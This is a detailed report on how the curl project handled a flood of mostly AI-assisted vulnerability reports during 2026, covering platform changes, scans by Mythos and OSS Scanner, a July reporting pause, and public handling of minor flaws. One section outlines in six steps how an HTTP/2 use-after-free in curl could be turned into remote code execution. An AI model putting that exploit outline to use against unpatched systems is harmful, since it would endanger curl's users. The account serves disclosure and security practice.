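On 25 February, Stenberg published 15 complaints on daniel.haxx.se. One was that GitHub emailed the full text of every report to the team, and nobody could turn this off. This was a security risk because email is not reliably encrypted all the way from sender to reader, so the details of an unfixed flaw could leak.

The team also could not publish rejected reports on GitHub, which it had been doing on HackerOne. It could not label reports either, so it had no easy way to mark AI slop and count it later. Team members could not hide comments from the reporter, which made it awkward to discuss the reporter's behaviour. Blocking an abusive sender took more steps than elsewhere on GitHub.

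Other complaints came from curl's own practices. The project issues its own CVEs, but GitHub did not let the team edit the CVE number field. The form included a calculator for CVSS scores, which curl refuses to use. Someone also had to add the security team to each report by hand or with a script.

Stenberg sent the list to GitHub but did not expect quick changes, because some of the problems were fundamental. GitHub's competitors, such as GitLab and Codeberg, mostly had no comparable feature. With email, the team would have had trouble seeing which reports were still open and would have known nothing about a sender except whether it had banned them before. HackerOne already did most of what the team wanted, so curl officially returned on 1 March, still without paying bounties.

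### Eight reports in February

Only eight reports arrived during the GitHub month, according to *[Daniel's week] February 27, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026). That was about a quarter of December's pace and well below the 2025 average. The team confirmed one of them. Stenberg said the mistake had been in the code for over two decades, so it was probably CVE-2026-3784, which curl published on 11 March. That flaw had gone unnoticed for almost 25 years, longer than any other found in curl up to then.

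curl stopped paying for reports and left HackerOne at the same time, so the end of the bounty may not explain the whole drop. People looking through HackerOne for projects to report to would no longer have found curl there. Stenberg recognised this and suggested that the "sloptimists" might need time to work out where to send their reports. Some slop had still reached the GitHub inbox by 12 February, after the rewards ended.

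The return to HackerOne partly separated the effect of ending the reward from the effect of leaving the platform. New reports arrived as soon as the form reopened, and Stenberg had the impression that people had been waiting for it. They could not expect any money, so leaving HackerOne must have caused at least part of February's drop in reports. A better experiment would have kept curl on HackerOne and removed only the reward. Conditions in March were close to that, but the AI tools people used to find flaws were improving at the same time.

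### Reports without rewards

By mid-March, no reporter had even mentioned the lack of a reward, according to *[Daniel's week] March 13, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026). The team said several times during the reporting process that it did not pay, and had added a line to its security.txt file saying so. Stenberg thought it was far too early to judge the bounty's closure, and said only that slop "may" have become less frequent.

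The team received six reports the following week. It decided that four were not vulnerabilities and was still discussing the other two when Stenberg wrote *[Daniel's week] March 20, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026). Obvious slop was still rarer than before the closure.

He also thought the wave of findings from AI analysers, which had begun the previous autumn, might be passing. curl had fixed around 400 bugs in each of its two previous releases but only 264 in the March release, and the main AI tools seemed to have found most of what they could. A week later he ran one of these tools at its maximum setting and got almost a hundred more issues to investigate. He estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of them were accurate.

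The number of reports from outsiders kept rising too. Ten arrived in the week before April 4, according to *[Daniel's week] April 4, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026). By mid-April, curl was getting one every 20 hours on average, according to *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026), compared with about one every two days in 2025.

Some of these reports repeated familiar complaints. People regularly told the team that curl, if asked, would unpack a "zip bomb", a small compressed file that expands to an enormous size. curl's documentation already warned about this. The team now decided to apply the user's file size limit to the unpacked data as well, partly in the hope of ending the zip bomb reports.

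### High-quality chaos

On 22 April, Stenberg summed up the change in the blog post *High-Quality Chaos*. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and the team was confirming 15 to 16 per cent of them as vulnerabilities, a share at least as large as in 2024. The share that described ordinary bugs was much larger than before.

Almost all the reports showed signs of AI use, though reporters rarely said which tool they had used. Stenberg could tell AI was involved from the wording and from the duplicates, because different people were sending reports so similar in detail that he did not believe people could have written them independently. Most of these reports were very good, whereas a year earlier such signs had usually meant that a report was worthless.

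The team's verdicts were sometimes close. On 17 April it confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the next release, then decided the same day that it was just a bug. Reporters could also dispute a verdict by appealing to MITRE, an organisation involved in running the CVE system. One had done so after the team refused to issue a CVE in November 2025, but the appeal failed in June.

In November 2026, Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that an average of about 43 per cent of reports earlier that year had been bugs but not vulnerabilities. The share had been 19 per cent up to October 2024. If April's rate of confirmed vulnerabilities is added, close to three in five reports in 2026 identified something the maintainers needed to fix, compared with about one in three in the bounty's good years.

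At one report every 20 hours, curl would receive almost 440 a year. The remaining two in five, which described neither a vulnerability nor a bug, would come to about 180, as many as all the reports curl received in 2025. The team may therefore have had nearly as many reports to reject as before, although fewer were about invented code and more were about unclear documentation.

### "The tooling changed"

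Stenberg asked on Mastodon whether other open-source projects had noticed the same thing. People from 27 projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python, Django, git and Wireshark, said they had. He called the poll unscientific, and projects with nothing unusual to report had less reason to answer. Still, the 27 projects are varied, and they include Ruby, one of the projects where HackerOne had found no meaningful rise in reports during 2025.

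A reader asked why report quality had improved so suddenly in March and what curl had changed. Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

This is not literally true, because curl had stopped paying in January and changed platform twice. But neither change could have improved the reports sent to the Linux kernel, so better tools are the most likely reason for the increase in accurate findings. Better tools explain the disappearance of slop at curl less well, since Nextcloud and Turso, which were still paying rewards that spring, were still getting plenty of it. The closure may have helped drive the worst reporters away from curl while better tools brought in other people, or the same people may have stayed and started getting better answers from their chatbots. Figures on who sent the reports before and after the closure could help settle this,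 but nobody has published any.

Just after the post appeared, curl went several days without a report. In *[Daniel's week] April 24, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026), Stenberg wondered whether there was some truth in the jokes that blamed the lull on AI companies' higher prices. The reports soon resumed.

### The Mythos scan

In April, Anthropic announced an AI model, Mythos, and said it was too good at finding security flaws to release to the public. It gave selected companies early access and offered access to open-source projects through the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation. Stenberg accepted and signed a contract, but weeks later he still didn't have the promised access. Instead, someone who already had access used Mythos to scan curl for him, and he received the results on 6 May.

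The scan covered 178,000 lines of code. Several instances of the model read files in parallel, and a main session then checked each suspected flaw against the code. It also used curl's list of past vulnerabilities to look for similar mistakes elsewhere.

The resulting report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". Stenberg was amused that an AI had confirmed its own findings. He and his colleagues spent several hours on the five and reached different conclusions:

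- Three were false positives. They concerned limitations that curl's documentation already explained to programmers.
- One was just a bug.
- One was a vulnerability, which the team graded LOW.

The vulnerability involved STARTTLS, which turns an unencrypted connection into an encrypted one. After a transfer, curl keeps the connection open for later transfers to reuse. It should reuse a connection only if both transfers have the same encryption settings, but for several protocols, including those for email, it did not compare the settings. For example, if a program had accepted an unverified server for one transfer, curl might use the same connection for another that required verification. The advisory, reproduced in CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN678* (2026), credits the discovery to Andrew Nesbitt, "powered by Mythos".

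The scan also found about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false positives. Stenberg was grateful for these but concluded that the hype about Mythos had been "primarily marketing", since he saw no evidence that it found more, or more advanced, faults than the tools curl had already used. He acknowledged that curl had already fixed many of the easier bugs using those tools, and that the model might do better on other software.

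The dates in curl's June advisories support Stenberg's view of this scan. Between 8 and 22 May, other people reported at least ten vulnerabilities that the team confirmed. All ten were in the version of curl released a week before the Mythos results arrived, so the scan had missed them. One had been there since March 2001, a record for curl. But this was only one scan, and he hoped to have curl scanned again with Mythos and other models until they stopped finding new problems.

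### Who reported flaws for nothing

The June advisories also show that companies and individuals were still looking for flaws in curl without a reward. AISLE, which had reported several in late 2025, found six of the 18 vulnerabilities in the June release. Joshua Rogers, whose long lists had started the previous autumn's run of fixes, reported at least four of those six as a member of AISLE's research team. Other reports came from researchers at Microsoft and Tencent, and from individuals, some of whom used only a HackerOne alias.

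AISLE did not need curl's money, because finding flaws in well-known software is good advertising for a company that sells a code analyser. *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026) quotes its boast of having "led all security organizations" in the release. The individuals' motives are harder to guess, though they received public credit. In January, Stenberg hoped that people would keep reporting real flaws without payment, and by June they were reporting far more than when curl paid.

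### The Trail of Bits review

In early June, an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week examining curl as part of a programme with OpenAI. The engineer gave the curl team a list of 22 issues. By 12 June the team was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability, according to *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026). The others were ordinary bugs, unclear documentation and a few false positives.

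Engineers at Trail of Bits had already filtered this list. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), which announced the programme, acknowledges that AI models still produce many false positives, which can add to maintainers' backlogs. The engineers therefore reproduced each finding, removed duplicates and reassessed severity before a maintainer saw anything. They also wrote patches where the project wanted them.

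This is close to what Stenberg had asked of reporters since 2025, and it seems to have prevented most nonsense reports. The team still had to assess 22 issues, most of which led to some work, though only one was dangerous enough for a CVE.

### "The pressure"

On Thursday 14 May, a national holiday when Stenberg was mostly away from his keyboard, 18 reports arrived within 24 hours. He wrote in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026) that two years earlier, that many would have been about two months' worth. The team hurried to assess them because it did not know when another day like that would come.

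On 26 May, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure* that curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times as many as in 2024. Twelve confirmed vulnerabilities, already a record, were waiting for the next release, which was still about four weeks away.

curl had published eight vulnerabilities on 29 April, according to daniel.haxx.se, so the queue had grown from nothing in less than a month. It kept growing, and so did Stenberg's forecasts for the year.

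| Date in 2026 | Confirmed and awaiting release | Forecast of CVEs for the year |
|---|---|---|
| 22 April | at least 6 | close to 50 |
| 18 May | 7 | – |
| 26 May | 12 | at least 60 |
| 5 June | 13 | about 60 |
| 12 June | 18 | more than 70 |

The team had confirmed about 12 vulnerabilities in the whole of 2025.

Each accurate report meant more work than a false one. The team can close a false report after investigating it and explaining why the claim is wrong. If the claim is right, somebody then has to write a patch, and Stenberg complained in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026) that very few reporters helped with that. Somebody also has to search the project's history for the change that introduced the fault, which may be decades old, to work out which versions are affected.

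The next step is the advisory. In Help Net Security's *Behind the scenes of cURL with its founder*, Stenberg explained that it identifies the exact changes that introduced and fixed the problem, and that the team asks the reporter to help check that it covers every angle. Throughout this process, the team has to keep the details secret and answer the reporter's messages. It does most of this even for a flaw rated LOW. After interviewing Stenberg and Stefan Eissing in September, Bressers (2026) wrote that the cost of finding a vulnerability had fallen dramatically while the cost of fixing one had not changed.

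Accurate reports were also harder to ignore. Stenberg wrote that the team could in theory ignore them, but its members had a conscience and felt obliged to fix flaws in software they had helped put on devices everywhere. If they fell behind, they would have a growing list of possible security problems they did not yet understand, a prospect he found mentally draining. He had complained in 2025 of wasting his time, but he now thought the time was well spent and that there was not enough of it.

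He was spending almost all his days on security reports. He normally worked 50 hours a week on curl and was now working more than ever. His wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. He worried about his colleagues and thought he might soon have to cut back.

Other work on curl suffered. In *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026), Stenberg said he had apologised to the project's mailing list for leaving so many proposed changes unreviewed. In the release notes of 24 June, Stenberg (2026) wrote that the vulnerability reports had kept the team from adding as many new features as it had wanted to.

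Stenberg wanted more of the companies that use curl to buy support contracts, which would pay for more developers to share the work. He did not expect many to do so. He envied projects that had once released a disastrous bug, because some of them had received money and full-time engineers afterwards. Two companies, Automattic and CodeRabbit, had recently become sponsors at $1,000 a month each, which was not enough to pay for another full-time maintainer.

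He did see a good side, which was that every accurate report led to a fix and almost nobody was finding terrible flaws. On 24 June curl published 18 vulnerabilities, the most it had ever announced in one release, and the team rated four of them MEDIUM and 14 LOW. It had not published a HIGH vulnerability since the SOCKS5 overflow of October 2023. So the maintainers were exhausting themselves over real flaws that were unlikely to hurt many people.

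Reports slowed in the week before the release, then picked up again. "The deluge is not over," Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026). He was convinced it would end eventually but could not say whether that would take six months or four years. He expected the age of newly reported vulnerabilities to fall sharply first, as people ran out of old mistakes to find, but the median age was still over six years. Stenberg had announced on 15 June that curl would accept no vulnerability reports in July, which would give the team a rest (*curl summer of bliss*, Stenberg, 2026).

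## The July pause and the public handling of minor vulnerabilities, July to December 2026

The break Stenberg had announced, the "curl summer of bliss", lasted almost five weeks. The curl project closed its HackerOne form from midnight on 1 July until nine in the morning on 3 August.

### July without reports

Anyone who found a security flaw in curl had to wait until August to report it, and emailing the project's security address did not get around this. People could still report ordinary bugs and propose changes on GitHub. Stenberg also delayed the next release by two weeks, to 2 September, to leave time to deal with whatever had piled up.

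Customers with a paid support contract kept their usual service. Stenberg told others worried about an emergency that the team would read about it in August, or sooner if they bought a contract.

Before the pause, Stenberg learned that organisations authorised to issue their own CVEs must respond to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours, a rule the plan seemed to break. He answered that curl could ignore them anyway. In an emergency, he wrote in *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026), the organisation above curl in the CVE system could assign an identifier. Nobody needed one in July. An identifier alone would not have protected users, because somebody would still have had to write the fix.

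The maintainers felt relieved within days. They reviewed changes that had been waiting for months, went back to code they had neglected, and took holidays. One person sent a report to Stenberg's private address, and he ignored it. He called the break "possibly our best project decision in a long while" and expected to repeat it. Several other open-source projects took time off too.

No company bought a support contract to stay covered during July. Stenberg concluded that commercial users were not worried. Many may not have known about the break, since most companies that use curl never contact the project.

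On the day the break ended, he wrote that he did not yet know whether it had helped attackers, but "it would surprise me." A researcher who found a flaw on 1 July had to wait 33 days to report it, and an attacker could have found the same flaw in that time. Attacks through an unreported flaw can go unnoticed for months, so the lack of known attacks in July did not show that there had been none.

### What arrived in August

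Stenberg feared that people had saved up their findings and would send them all at once, with many duplicates. The first report came 30 minutes after the form reopened. But only seven arrived that week, and the team confirmed one of them, with severity LOW, according to *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026).

In May, curl received more than one report a day. If researchers had kept working at that pace through July and saved their results, the team would have found more than 30 reports waiting. Most researchers must have looked at other software instead or lost interest. Stenberg was on the security teams of a few other projects that had not paused, and they were still receiving reports at nearly the same rate, so curl's pause probably caused the lull.

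The second week was also quiet, apart from one piece of AI slop. Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] August 14, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026) that the sender seemed to have been "grossly misled by his AI", and the team banned him.

The quiet did not last. The team published ten CVEs with the September release, nine for curl and libcurl and one for wcurl, a small companion tool. Ten days later, it had confirmed thirteen more vulnerabilities. Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] September 13, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026) that he had just emptied the inbox when the next wave arrived.

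By 18 September, curl had published 45 CVEs in 2026 and had another 20 waiting. At the project's conference in May, the developers had estimated 55 for the whole year. In *[Daniel's week] September 18, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026), Stenberg wondered whether the total would stay below 80.

### The first HIGH flaw in three years

One of those 20 was much worse than the rest. Luna Tong, who works at Anthropic, reported it on 15 September after finding it with OSS Scanner, the company's new service for scanning open-source code. The curl team confirmed it within hours, graded it HIGH and brought the next release forward by two weeks, to 14 October.

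The flaw, CVE-2026-92392, is a "use-after-free": the program gives a block of memory back to the system but later uses it as if it still held the old contents. It affected uploads over HTTP/2, a version of the web protocol that can carry several transfers over one connection. libcurl keeps a record called a handle for each transfer, and a larger one, the multi handle, for a group of transfers. Stenberg (2026), in *A UAF turned RCE*, described the attack roughly as follows:

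1. A program starts uploading data to the attacker's server.
2. The server makes curl pause the upload, sends back part of a response and cancels the transfer, but leaves the connection open.
3. curl ends the transfer but by mistake keeps a pointer to its handle, meaning a note of where the handle is in memory.
4. The program frees the handle, then begins to clean up the multi handle.
5. During the clean-up, curl sets aside memory for incoming data, and this can be the same memory that the handle used to occupy. curl also sends the server a request that leaks some of the program's memory addresses. Modern operating systems randomise these addresses, so the attacker needs the leak to prepare a working attack.
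6. The server's data overwrites the old handle. curl then follows its leftover pointer, finds an address that the attacker put there, and runs the code it leads to.

The attack would rarely work in practice. The upload must be about 135 kilobytes, the server needs a valid certificate, and the attacker must know what kind of processor the victim uses. The program must also allocate memory in a particular pattern, which varies between Linux distributions and between applications. Even then, the attacker has only about 23 bytes for the code. Stenberg thought a crash was much more likely than a takeover, so the team did not grade the flaw CRITICAL.

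Tong's written claim resembled the invented HTTP/3 report of May 2025, but Tong supplied a complete software environment in which anyone could reproduce the problem. Stenberg urged his readers to try it. Tong also reported the problem with no prospect of a reward from curl.

If Tong had found the flaw at the start of July, the team would not have read the report for a month.

### AISLE's 35 CVEs

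Stenberg announced 22 pending vulnerabilities on 7 October, in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026). Two more followed within days. On 14 October, curl published all 24, a record for one release, as he noted in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026).

The same day, the project published curl's fifth external audit, by AISLE. AISLE's engineers had found 35 published curl CVEs in about a year, more than any other person or group ever had, according to *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026). In the title of a blog post that Stenberg linked to, AISLE said 18 of them were in that day's release.

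If so, one company found three-quarters of the flaws in curl's largest release. Over the whole year, it found about half of the roughly 70 CVEs curl had published. The paid bounty had also depended heavily on one contributor, Harry Sintonen. Stenberg credited AISLE's results to "a team of skilled humans" as well as its tools. AISLE's employees had contributed several dozen changes to curl's code.

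### Ten reports a day

The team had stopped assessing reports for a few days before the release so that it could finish the work without interruption. By 16 October it had confirmed five more vulnerabilities. Stenberg had some spare time to catch up on Saturday 17 October, but about ten new reports arrived each day that weekend and into the following week. At that rate, curl would receive more reports in nine days than in all of 2024. He spent most of the week sorting through them, and by its end the team had thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities for the next release, according to *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026).

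This led Stenberg to announce on 20 October that, from the 26th, people should report LOW and MEDIUM vulnerabilities as public GitHub issues. Only HIGH and CRITICAL ones would stay private on HackerOne. He described the policy as part of a "survival strategy" and warned that it might not be the last step.

Reporters who are unsure of the severity can still start on HackerOne. If the team thinks the problem is below HIGH, it asks them to resubmit it on GitHub, then closes and publishes the original report. Under curl's written policy, this request only moves the discussion to where others can join in, and does not mean the team accepts the problem as a vulnerability.

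### How the public process works

The team tracks the public reports with four labels, which Stenberg explained on 3 November:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| vuln:ASSESS | Somebody claims or suspects a security problem, and the team has not yet decided. |
| vuln:NONE | The problem has no security risk, or less than LOW requires. The team treats it as just a bug. |
| vuln:LOW | The team has confirmed a vulnerability and graded it LOW. |
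| vuln:MEDIUM | The team has confirmed a vulnerability and graded it MEDIUM. |

Anyone can comment while the team is deciding, and the team will reconsider a verdict if someone argues convincingly against it. Once a fix works, a maintainer merges it and closes the issue. The security advisory stays open as a separate draft until the release so readers can correct it.

Stenberg admitted that working in public would not reduce the work each report needs, but he hoped that more people would share it. Outsiders could help judge the claim, work out which change introduced the fault and check the fix. Checking fixes had become a particular problem because, whenever curl published a set of CVEs, "an army of AI-using researchers" gave them to their models to look for similar mistakes nearby or for something the fix had missed. If they did this before the release, the team could correct everything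 in the same release.

The drawback is that attackers can read the reports too. Stenberg conceded that they would get a "slightly longer window of opportunity" and called this unfortunate but unavoidable. How much longer depends on the case. Attackers previously had to recognise the unlabelled fix among hundreds of other public changes, but now a label points them to the problem. If the new policy had applied when Sintonen reported a password leak in November 2024, anyone could have read about it for all 33 days before the fixed version came out.

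The team publicly reserves a CVE number as soon as it confirms a flaw, but sends the details to the CVE database only on release day. Until then, a company that relies on a vulnerability scanner will probably not be alerted to the flaw, although an attacker who follows curl on GitHub can study it. Operating system makers can also follow curl there, and Stenberg hoped that some would pick up fixes earlier.

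Secrecy also protected users less than before. Duplicate reports were common, so an attacker with similar tools could probably find a flaw without reading about it. The same is true of flaws rated HIGH, but the team still keeps those private because a mistake with one would do users much more harm.

Some people worried that researchers would mistake a HIGH-severity flaw for a minor one and publish it. Stenberg saw little risk of this because it was "basically unheard of" for a reporter to understate a problem.

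### Why curl could not ignore minor flaws

The team had discussed dismissing every LOW report, which would have been simpler. It decided against this because a reporter whose real vulnerability it refused could appeal, and another organisation could issue the CVE instead. The team would then have to deal with the consequences of a CVE it had not written. Getting a CVE number takes the team only one automated request, according to *a CVE dispute* (2026).

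The curl team could still be stricter about what counted as LOW severity. Stenberg complained that AI models kept finding strange sequences of calls or combinations of options that made curl misbehave but that no real program was likely to use. In other cases the fault appeared every time, so a developer would notice it at once and never ship the program. He thought issuing CVEs for these problems didn't benefit users and only made work for the project and everyone who has to respond to a CVE. That autumn the team gradually raised the threshold and treated more of them as ordinary bugs.

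Other people wanted him to ignore AI-assisted reports altogether, many because they objected to AI on ethical grounds. He answered on 22 October that refusing to fix a real vulnerability because AI had found it would leave users exposed. curl has no legal duty to fix anything, but it has a reputation to protect, and some of its maintainers sell support contracts that include secure releases.

Stenberg also thought these critics' information was out of date. He said that invented reports had been "practically gone" since spring 2026, but that many people still believed they were a problem for curl. The banned sender in August was an exception.

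### Anthropic's 45 findings

Stenberg thought it would be useful for curl to join the programme because OSS Scanner had found the HIGH-severity flaw. Max Dymond, another maintainer, applied at the end of October. Early on 5 November the project received an automated email with the subject "Disclosing 45 security vulnerabilities in curl".

The scanner had rated one finding MEDIUM and the other 44 LOW. The package also contained 23 findings that it classed as ordinary bugs, which the team set aside for later. Each of the 45 had its own report and a reproducer, and many had a proposed fix. Stenberg posted them on GitHub over several days so that his colleagues would not have to face them all at once. Within two weeks of the email, they had reached a first verdict on every one:

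- Five were vulnerabilities, all rated LOW. One of them was the finding that the scanner had rated MEDIUM.
- Thirty-six were just bugs.
- Three were not bugs at all.
- One was completely wrong. It had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

The team therefore confirmed only 11 per cent of the claims, a lower share than in the bounty's good years. The other results suggest that the reports were much better than such a low rate would once have implied.

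| | Vulnerabilities | Just bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports to the bounty up to October 2024 (477) | 15% | 19% | 65% |
| OSS-Scanner findings, November 2026 (45) | 11% | 80% | 9% |

In the bounty's better years, the team usually found nothing to fix in the vulnerability claims it rejected. In the November batch, however, nine out of ten rejected claims described a real bug. The scanner usually found real bugs but overstated their danger. Stenberg judged the reports high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities".

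The confirmed rate now depends heavily on where the team draws the line between a LOW vulnerability and just a bug, and the team had recently moved that line. If, for illustration, it would have accepted nine of the 36 bugs as vulnerabilities under the older standard, the confirmed rate for the same reports would have been 31 per cent. A falling rate in late 2026 could therefore mean that the team had become stricter.

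The batch was atypical because it came from one company's scanner and its share of ordinary bugs was almost twice the average for reports earlier in 2026. Still, a low confirmation rate is no longer enough to conclude that reporters are inventing problems.

It also gives little information about the workload. Forty-one of the 45 findings needed a fix. A few of the proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through a very long report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed on 18 November. No user had ever complained about these problems. Stenberg called them theoretical and wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

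He had shown an extreme example of this imbalance in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), his slides for a talk on 6 October. According to Contrast Security, an AI scan of one large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, checking them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. Anthropic's scan of curl was free for the project, but the maintainers still had to check the findings.

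### Whether the help came

Public reporting attracted people, though many came to fix bugs rather than to assess vulnerabilities. By 21 November, more than 200 people had contributed code to curl in 2026, a record for one year. Fourteen people had made at least ten changes each that year, and five of them were newcomers. Stenberg thought the many new public issues gave would-be contributors more places to start. Some volunteers fixed AI-reported bugs.

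This help needed supervision, and Stenberg was now spending more of his time reviewing other people's code, which he considered good for curl in the long run. Many of the newcomers were using AI. In October he had complained of people who answered questions with long generated texts, perhaps because they did not understand their own changes, and the project responded by limiting everyone to two open pull requests at a time. The rise in contributors had begun before the policy changed, so the policy can explain only part of it.

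An immediate benefit of handling reports in public was that unconfirmed ones were easy to reclassify. In the week to 21 November, eight reports arrived and the team confirmed none. Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026) that a maintainer could turn one into an ordinary bug report by changing its label, because the reports were already on GitHub.

The team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by 17 November, according to *Actual curl rewrites in rust* (Stenberg, 2026), nearly seven times as many as in all of 2025. A language with safer memory handling than C would probably have prevented only 14 of the 81.

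Another 25 findings from Anthropic arrived in the first week of December, all rated LOW. The team postponed them until after the release planned for 9 December, for which it had 19 CVEs ready, according to *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026). Those CVEs would bring the year's total to 88, including the 69 already published, compared with nine in 2025. Reports were still arriving in large numbers, but Stenberg found them harder to count because most people now sent them straight to GitHub.
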